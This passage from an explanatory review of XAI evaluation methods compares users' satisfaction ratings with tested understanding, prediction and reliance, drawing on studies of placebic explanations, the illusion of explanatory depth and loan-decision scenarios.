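Hoffman and colleagues illustrate this with an expert's explanation of cruise control. They count ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions. They print only two of the propositions, but the text divides naturally into these six:

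- A magnet is mounted on the drive shaft.
- The control unit detects the shaft's rotation.
- The control unit calculates the car's speed.
- The control unit controls an electric motor.
- The motor is linked to the accelerator.
- The device adjusts the engine speed for as long as it is switched on.

Suppose a user writes that a magnet is on the drive shaft, that the control unit works out the car's speed, and that the unit runs an electric motor. She has stated three of the six propositions, so her completeness is 50%. If she also writes that the device brakes when the car goes downhill and steers round bends, her completeness is still 50%, even though these false beliefs make her a more dangerous driver than a user who stated only the first three propositions.

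Her result should therefore be reported as "three of six stated, two errors". Subtracting the errors would leave her with one point, the same score as a cautious user who stated one proposition and got nothing wrong. They need different help, since the cautious user has gaps to fill and she has false beliefs to give up.

The reference explanation needs checking too. The expert's text here closely resembles the deliberately *bad* explanation that Hoffman and colleagues wrote to test the satisfaction scale, including the details about the magnet and the engine speed. According to their good explanation, the device keeps the car at the speed the driver set and doesn't brake downhill. A driver who states both facts would get no credit for either, because neither is among the six propositions. Coders need a category for statements that are true but missing from the reference. Someone should also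 decide beforehand which propositions matter, since knowing about the brakes matters much more to a driver than knowing where the magnet sits.

Two people should code the answers independently. Baer and colleagues had two coders sort 200 short answers into right, wrong and no pattern. They agreed on 86.5% (a kappa of 0.745) and settled the rest by discussion. Longer answers take far more work to code. Explaining something helps people understand it, so a teach-back task can improve the understanding it is supposed to measure. It is safer to run the task after the predictions.

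Diagrams avoid some of the problems with describing a system in words. The user draws the system's parts and labels the links between them, and the researcher turns each link into a proposition and scores it in the same way. An applicant could correctly draw arrows from income, credit history and loan term to the decision, but the diagram probably wouldn't show that any term over thirty years means a refusal.

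### Finding faults in an explanation

People can often recognise a mistake that they wouldn't have mentioned unprompted. In the task that Hoffman and colleagues call the glitch detector, users read an explanation containing deliberate errors and mark what seems wrong. For example, the explanation could include the false claim from the bad cruise-control text that the device adjusts the car's gears.

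The score has to penalize false alarms, or users could get full marks by rejecting every statement. Suppose an explanation has ten statements, four of them false. A user who rejects all ten has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so subtracting the second from the first gives her a score of zero. A user who rejects three of the false statements and one of the true ones scores 75% minus 17%, or 58 points.

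Users may miss an error because it fits what they already believe. Hoffman and colleagues warn about *knowledge shields*, arguments that people use to protect an oversimplified understanding. An officer who is sure that the system considers only income might blame a typing mistake when it rejects a rich applicant. The researcher should tell everyone afterwards which statements were false, since users may otherwise remember them as facts.

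In the short version of ShadowBox, the user reads a question, such as how cruise control works, and a proposed answer, which need not contain deliberate errors. She lists what is right or helpful about the answer and what is wrong or problematic, then compares her list with an expert's. The comparison may change her mind, so the researcher must collect her list beforehand and score only that.

Hoffman and colleagues' sample list includes the complaints that the explanation is too technical and that cruise control probably doesn't detect the engine speed. Only the complaint about engine speed reveals much about the user's mental model. Criticisms of style are useful to whoever writes the explanation, but they shouldn't count towards understanding.

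### Why two tasks can disagree

These tasks call on different abilities. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines understanding as having one or more of a set of abilities, so a person may have one without another. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) separates comprehension from "enabledness", roughly the ability to act, and argues that recalling facts does not test understanding. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) adds that someone can replicate a system's process without understanding it.

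Baer and colleagues found that some people could predict an AI's classifications without correctly naming its rule. Participants looked at wavy lines, each with a highlighted region, and predicted how the AI would classify them. The AI classified each line by whether it had a peak or a valley in one particular place. Among the 51 people whose highlighting was fully accurate, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have been unable to put what they had learned into words, and others may have learned to use the highlighting without working out what the AI was doing.

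People who named the rule didn't always make good predictions either. With accurate highlighting, 12 of the 14 who named it predicted well. With highlighting that was 85% accurate, only 8 of 17 did, perhaps because they knew what to look for but sometimes looked in the wrong place.

*Measures for explainable AI* cites a study in which people with better diagrams didn't make better predictions. This can happen when, for example, an applicant knows every factor but not how the system combines them. The reverse also happens. In older experiments, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite having wrong beliefs about it. They may have learned which action works in each situation, which is enough until they face an unfamiliar one.

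Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one task. One combination that takes little effort is a balanced prediction test in which users also rate their confidence and explain a few of their answers. If an officer predicts well but gives wrong reasons, the researcher can add what-if cases where those reasons would produce wrong predictions. If her reasons are right but her predictions are poor, she probably needs worked examples more than another description of the system.

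### Can performance stand in for understanding?

Coding explanations and diagrams is slow, so Hoffman and colleagues suggest first giving these tasks to a representative group of 10 to 12 participants. If the quality of their mental models matches their performance, later studies might measure performance alone.

Twelve people are enough to discover common misconceptions. If 20% of users share one, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 12 will have it. But 12 people are far too few to establish that performance can replace the other tests, because a correlation of 0.6 between understanding and performance would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.87. With 160 people, the interval would run from about 0.49 to 0.69.

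Even a strong correlation between understanding and performance might not show that understanding improves decisions. Experienced officers may understand the system better and also make better decisions for some other reason. An explanation could also improve performance without improving understanding, as a new label reading "follow the system" might. The team therefore needs to compare explanations as well as people, to find out whether an explanation that improves performance also improves understanding.

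The match would also have to hold for the users, cases and system in the later studies. If the first 12 people saw only routine loans, their results would be weak evidence about unusual ones, and an update to the system could eliminate the match. Repeating the full tests on a small group after each major change would be prudent. Hoffman and colleagues propose checking the match by comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers with an expert's.

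### Understanding, performing and relying

Understanding, performance and reliance are scored against different criteria. Users show understanding when they correctly predict the system's output, even if that output is wrong. They perform well when their final decision is right. They show *appropriate reliance* when they follow the system if it is right and override it if it is wrong. Hsiao, Yang and colleagues (2021) also distinguish the three in *Roadmap of Designing Cognitive Metrics for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They prefer objective measures where possible, and rate self-reports as merely acceptable for understanding.

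Suppose three officers decide on 100 past loans whose outcomes the lender knows, with a system that is right about 80 of them.

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the system's output on a balanced test | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| Follows the system when it is right | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Overrides it when it is wrong | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 80 | 80 | 84 |

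Officers A and B perform equally well, although only B understands the system. Officer C understands less than B but makes better decisions, perhaps because she knows more about borrowers. A study that measured only correct decisions would not show these differences in understanding.

An officer who agrees with the system isn't necessarily relying on it, because she may have reached the same decision by herself. The researcher can tell the difference by recording the officer's decision before and after she sees the system's recommendation. The prediction test has to be separate, because she can't predict an output she has already seen.

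Researchers also need to report the two reliance rates separately, because their effect on performance depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose the lender improves its system until it is right about 95 loans in 100. If Officer C still follows 90% of its right answers and overrides 60% of its wrong ones, she will make about 88 or 89 right decisions, while Officer A, who still understands nothing, will make 95.

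## Comparing ratings with what users understand and do

Officer A predicts the system's behavior no better than chance, yet she might sincerely agree with every item on the satisfaction scale. If many users are like her, a team that relies on satisfaction ratings may choose explanations that don't help users understand the system.

A developer choosing between two letters wants to know whether readers better understand the letter with the higher ratings. A manager deciding which officers need training wants to know whether the officers who give high ratings are the ones who understand the system. Ratings could be useful for one of these decisions but not the other. Most experiments address the developer's question, because they compare the average ratings and scores of groups.

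### Why people overrate their understanding

In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil reported that people rated their understanding of devices and natural phenomena lower after having to explain them. They named this initial overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It is stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures or the plots of films, and later researchers also found it in people's understanding of voting and mental disorders.

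Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, lists four likely causes. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They can name the parts of a system and mistake this for knowing how the parts work. They don't have a clear idea of what a complete explanation would include, so they can't check their own as easily as they can check whether they have named a capital city. Most people also rarely practise explaining complicated things. An officer who has seen the system highlight income and credit history on a hundred applications can name both, but she may not notice that she doesn't know how the system combines them.

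Meyers (2023) reports in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining something else can have the same effect. So if the officer rates her understanding of the system lower after describing it, she may just have become more modest, rather than found a particular gap in her knowledge. A researcher could check by having a comparison group describe how a bicycle works instead.

Reasons can also satisfy people without telling them anything. In 1978, Langer and two colleagues showed that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one, which they called *placebic*. The effect has a limit. As *Beyond Satisfaction* summarises it, people accept an empty reason for a small inconvenience and consider the content carefully only when something prompts them to. A placebic explanation of our loan refusal would be "The system refused your application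 because it did not meet the criteria for approval." The applicant has good reason to notice that this is empty, but an officer with thirty more files to read may overlook it.

### Empty explanations and trust

In a lab study, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had 30 people use an app that recommends food with real explanations, placebic ones or none. They concluded that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones.

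They were right to say "may". The question is a good one, but the study was too small to answer it. With about ten people in each group, even identical averages would be consistent with a true difference of almost a standard deviation in either direction.

Other experiments have had mixed results. According to the review in *Beyond Satisfaction*, one found that placebic explanations made people agree more with an AI classifier than no explanation did, while in another such explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people using an image classifier underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) tested plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses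 about which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than with none.

The faults in these studies' explanations differed in how easy they were to see. A placebic explanation is true and easy to read, so nothing about it looks wrong, whereas a heat map that highlights the wrong part of a picture looks wrong at once. People seem to give lower ratings for faults they can see, so ratings are more likely to catch these than faults in explanations that read smoothly.

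### Preferring the explanation that hides mistakes

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked participants to decide whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in 24 photographed meals. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each meal and was right three times in four. For half of the meals, it also showed four photographs of meals presented as similar. For the other half, it listed the ingredients it had recognised.

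Of the 102 participants, 65 saw both kinds of explanation. Most of them preferred the lists of ingredients to the photographs (63%), trusted the lists more (65%) and found them more helpful (68%). But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the photographs (*p* = .01). The photographs sometimes revealed the mistake, for instance when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries and showed plates of fries.

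The AI made only three mistakes with each kind of explanation, so the 15-point difference amounts to less than half a meal per person. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with the lists (81%) and the photographs (78%), and overall accuracy hardly differed. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people reacted in the same way, accuracy would be slightly higher with the lists (79% against 77%), but that depends on the three-point difference between 81% and 78%, which could be due to chance. Preferring the lists was therefore a mistake mainly if the AI errs often or its errors have serious consequences.

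Buçinca and colleagues also had 183 other people predict the AI's answers instead of making their own decisions. These people preferred the photographs (62%) and predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation (64%). This result is a problem for prediction tests as well as for ratings, because the test showed no difference between explanations that did affect how often people caught the AI's mistakes. This is probably because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it when judging a meal. A team that wants explanations to improve decisions therefore needs to test the decisions people make with them.

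Even the preferences depended on the task. When 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as people in the prediction experiment had. Thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention.

The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, which makes the reversal more credible. But they measured trust and preference with single questions rather than a satisfaction scale. Also, comparing two kinds of explanation can show only that ratings sometimes mislead, not how often.

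### What happens when people see their test results

Chromik and four colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in AI explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. Red and blue shading showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 took part alone online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

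| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the AI's estimates only | (not asked) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants rated themselves 4.33 before seeing any explanation. The explanations therefore added less than half a point, and a researcher who saw only the 4.75 would have greatly overestimated their effect.

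Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only among participants with a moderator, who spent 11 minutes on it on average, while the online participants spent less than seven. Having to explain something corrects the illusion only if people make a real attempt.

The test questions by themselves changed people's ratings very little. People averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. They didn't notice how badly they were doing until they saw their results, and then the online ratings dropped by a full point, to below their starting level. So a test may not make later ratings more realistic unless people also see their scores.

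The test was hard because six of its questions required people to choose the right fifth of the risk scale. Across the whole test, their answers were off by about one step on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they had learned something. The study had no group that rated itself repeatedly without taking a test, so part of the final drop in ratings may reflect disappointment at a low score. Still, people rated their understanding 4.6 out of 7 and then answered a third of the questions correctly, which suggests that their ratings were a poor measure of what they understood.

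### Pension ages: equally satisfied, unequally taught

*Beyond Satisfaction* (December 2025) makes the most direct comparison of satisfaction with tested understanding. Its 189 participants, recruited online, chose the best age for people to start drawing US Social Security, the state pension, given each person's lifespan, marital status and basic benefit. They first practised on ten cases and saw the correct ages after answering. During practice, one group of 63 also received actionable explanations, another received placebic ones, and the third received none. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help.

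For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation was that people with long lifespans should file later because this raises their monthly payments. Only the actionable explanation gives users a rule they can apply to other cases.

| | Actionable | Placebic | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error in practice, in years | 2.95 | 3.36 | 3.23 |
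| Mean error in the test, in years | 2.52 | 3.05 | 2.87 |

The actionable group made smaller errors in the test than the placebic group (*p* = .0025), whose explanations didn't help. It also made smaller errors than the group without explanations, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = .073). It did earn significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups.

The two groups that had an AI agent were nearly equally satisfied with it. A non-significant difference can't establish that, so the researchers ran an *equivalence test*, which checks for evidence against the assumption that the groups differ by at least a chosen margin. With a margin of half a point on a seven-point scale, they got *p* = .048, just under the usual threshold of .05. Judging from the published statistics, satisfaction was about 0.05 points higher in the actionable group, and the data are compatible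 with it being almost 0.5 points higher.

The researchers used a margin of half a year in test error to treat the placebic group and the group without explanations as equivalent. But the actionable group beat the group without explanations by only 0.35 years, which is also less than the margin, so by the same standard actionable explanations were not much better than none.

A bigger problem is that two of the three items measuring "satisfaction with the agent" are about whether people enjoyed the agent or working with it, and only one mentions the explanations. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as a feeling of sufficient understanding. The items closest to that are in a different measure, "explanatory power", which covers whether the explanations helped people understand and gave them useful insight. The actionable group scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on that measure. The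 difference wasn't significant (*p* = .091), but with 63 people per group the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The study is fairly good evidence that people can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing, but it doesn't show that the Explanation Satisfaction Scale would have missed the difference between the groups.

People who received placebic explanations were no more satisfied with the practice round than people who received no explanations (*p* = .61), so the study offers little support for the idea that any explanation satisfies people more than none.

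### More control, the same understanding

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested the popular idea that people learn more from explanations they can adjust. Sixty-four students of technical subjects spent half an hour finding out how a classifier used five inputs labelled only with letters. They could generate as many counterfactual examples as they liked. The settings that produced the examples stayed fixed in one version, changed at random in another, and were controlled by the students with sliders in a third.

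| | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases selected plus sets of examples generated) | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Test score out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Self-reported understanding, 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored twice as much as students with the fixed version, but the two groups' test scores were about equal. Their satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly either, which is consistent with the test scores. Self-reported understanding, however, was highest in the fixed version and significantly lower with the sliders.

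Kölmel and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth in the fixed group. That is possible, but a self-rating of 4.27 out of 7 doesn't seem inflated beside a test score of 77%. The students with sliders may instead have underrated their understanding. They were the most frustrated and found the work most demanding, and people who struggle with something tend to feel that they haven't understood it.

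The satisfaction scores, from six adapted items of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, leaned in the opposite direction to self-reported understanding. The satisfaction differences could easily be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that satisfaction and felt understanding are separate, as the word "sufficiently" in the 2023 definition implies.

With about 21 students per group, the study can't rule out a true difference of about one point on the test. The paper's results table mistakenly gives an average of 2.45 for a part of the test that had only two questions, probably because two rows are swapped. The total isn't affected.

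### When ratings and tests agree

Ratings don't always mislead. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) had 118 people predict whether an AI would find pneumonia in 12 chest X-rays. One group could also see a version of each X-ray with the lungs clouded or cleared so that the AI would reach the opposite verdict. The other two groups saw the same X-rays with important areas highlighted by a standard method, LIME for one group and LRP for the other. Everyone then filled in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

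| Advantage of the altered X-rays, in standard deviations | Over LRP | Over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Correct descriptions of what the AI looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Explanation satisfaction | 0.70 | 0.64 |

All three measures favour the same explanation, and all the differences are significant. A team that had used only the satisfaction scale would have made the right choice but needed more people, because an effect of 0.67 takes about 35 people per group to detect reliably, while an effect of 1.5 takes about eight.

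The altered X-rays probably did better on both measures because their advantage was easy to see. Pneumonia shows up as cloudiness, and highlighting shows people where to look but not what the AI detected there. Some participants in the highlighting groups concluded that the AI was focusing on the spine or the armpits, and people that puzzled can tell that the explanation is missing something.

Participants also learned the AI's real answer after each prediction, before they rated anything. Those with the altered X-rays knew they were doing well, and this may have raised their satisfaction. The agreement would be more convincing if participants had given their ratings before learning the AI's answers.

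Kölmel and colleagues review other experiments, and ratings matched understanding or performance in only some of them. In one, people who explored several counterfactuals for a loan application did better on tests and were more satisfied than people who saw only one. In a 2025 experiment, understanding, satisfaction and trust all improved when users received counterfactuals they could give feedback on. But an interactive display of insurance prices raised satisfaction without improving understanding, and in another study people called interactive explanations more helpful although they performed no better than the AI alone.

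It is hard to estimate how often each pattern occurs because the studies are difficult to combine. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 user studies and found that only 19 used the same evaluation framework as another study in the set.

### Correlations between ratings and scores

None of these group comparisons answers the manager's question about individual officers. To answer it, researchers have to correlate each person's rating with that person's score, and few report this correlation. The table gives the available correlations, with signs set so that a positive number means people who gave higher ratings did better.

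| Study | What people rated | What researchers scored | People | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Satisfaction* | The practice round | Accuracy in the test | 189 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| *Beyond Satisfaction* | How much the explanations helped | Accuracy in the test | 126 | 0.32 | 0.15 to 0.47 |
| *Beyond Satisfaction* | The agent | Accuracy in the test | 126 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
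| Silva and colleagues | The explanations (30 items) | Correct answers with the agent's advice | 286 | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.26 |

Even the highest of these correlations is too low for judging individuals. At 0.39, ratings account for about 15% of the variation in scores, and at 0.15, about 2%.

The two higher correlations may also be inflated. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, people saw their error and their bonus after every test question and filled in the survey at the end. People who had earned a good bonus had a reason to say that the practice round prepared them well. The researchers conclude that the ratings followed people's performance more closely than the quality of the explanations. To find out whether ratings predict understanding, a team has to collect them before people learn how they did.

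The study by Silva and colleagues measured people's decisions rather than their understanding of the agent. Ratings differed clearly between the kinds of explanation, with counterfactuals scoring 0.92 standard deviations higher than probability tables. But the kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly in how many questions people got right, how long they took or how often they accepted the agent's advice.

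### Why the two come apart

One reason is *fluency*, the ease with which people take something in. A short, tidy explanation feels clear, and people mistake that feeling for having learned something. Fluency would explain why placebic explanations of pensions were as well received as useful ones, and why the students who struggled with sliders thought they had understood less. But it does not explain every result. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred lists of ingredients partly because the lists seemed to take more thought and therefore looked more competent.

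Users' own success probably influenced their ratings in the pension study and may have done so in the X-ray study. This influence can make ratings agree with performance as well as disagree with it. If the test is easy, everyone does well and rates the explanation highly, whether or not it helped.

Nearly all the participants in the studies above were laypeople or students, and *Beyond Satisfaction* cites evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task. An experienced loan officer, for example, would probably notice that an explanation ignores the borrower's debts. Knowledge of AI seems to help less. Chromik cites a study in which even data scientists took the visualizations produced by explanation tools at face value and missed problems in the data.

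Some of the disagreement comes from unreliable tests of understanding. Suppose the true correlation between satisfaction and understanding is 0.5, the satisfaction scale has a reliability of 0.85, and a short test of understanding has a reliability of only 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.33 (0.5 multiplied by the square root of 0.85 × 0.5). So the correlation of 0.32 in the pension study could reflect a fairly strong link, unless it arose only because people knew their scores. The correlation of 0.07 would still be weak after the same correction. Small samples also contribute to the disagreement, since a study with 20 people per group will often find a difference on one measure and miss an equally large one on the other.

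Across the studies, ratings reflect the faults people can notice. Readers can tell when an explanation is confusing, ugly or obviously irrelevant, but they can't easily tell when it leaves out a rule they will need for the next case, because they would already have to know the rule to notice it was missing. Ratings are therefore more useful for weeding out bad explanations than for choosing between two that both read well.

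### Does satisfaction matter anyway?

Defenders of satisfaction scales can reply that the scales were not designed to measure understanding. Satisfaction is valuable in itself, and it may determine whether people use a system at all. An officer who finds the explanations irritating will stop opening them, even if she would have learned a lot from them. Buçinca and colleagues criticize ratings but accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI.

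Feelings also matter when people have no choice about using the system. In the X-ray study, people who saw the altered pictures were considerably less angry and more relaxed than people who saw the LRP highlighting. Our applicant has to live with the lender's decision whatever he thinks of the letter, but he still gets some benefit if the letter leaves him calmer.

This defence is sound as long as the team claims only what it measured, but it becomes dangerous when the satisfied users also have to catch the system's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it. A team that optimised for approval would have chosen the misleading explanations. Satisfaction can reasonably be a main result for an applicant who only reads his letter, but it should never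 be the only one for an officer who can overrule the system.

### Four combinations and what to do about them

An evaluator who has both ratings and test scores will find one of four combinations, since each can be high or low. A test score counts as high if it is well above guessing and above the score of people who saw no explanation. A rating counts as high if it is higher than that of a reasonable alternative, because even poor explanations tend to get ratings above the midpoint.

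| Ratings | Test scores | Likely situation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The explanation works, at least on cases like those in the test | Keep it, and test unusual cases and real decisions |
| High | Low | Users think they understand and don't | Don't release it to people who must catch errors; find the false beliefs and correct them |
| Low | High | Users understand, but something else bothers them | Find out what, and change it without removing the content that taught them |
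| Low | Low | The explanation fails, or nobody read it | Check whether people opened it and what they wanted to know, then rewrite it |

The evaluator should act most quickly when users give high ratings but score low on understanding, because satisfied users won't complain. She should first make sure that the test was fair. A letter about one refusal can't teach applicants to predict the whole system, so they aren't at fault if they fail a test of that. If the test was fair, she can have officers predict a few cases and then show them the system's real answers. In the crowd-lending study, only this step lowered online participants' ratings of their own understanding. Most participants, both online and in moderated sessions, said it had helped them judge their understanding better.

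Users who score well but rate an explanation poorly may dislike the effort it took, as the students with sliders did, or the decision itself, so simplifying the explanation until they like it may be a mistake. An officer who learns from a clear explanation that the system penalises unmarried applicants may rate the explanation poorly because she dislikes what she learned. In that case, the lender should change the system rather than the explanation.

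Averages can hide these combinations. Suppose 60 of 100 officers are satisfied and 60 pass the test. They could be the same 60 people, or as many as 40 of the satisfied officers could have failed. If ratings and scores were unrelated, about 24 of the satisfied officers would have failed. The evaluator should count the people in each combination and interview a few from each. She shouldn't use the count to judge individual officers, because on a short test some officers who scored just below the pass mark would pass if they took it again.
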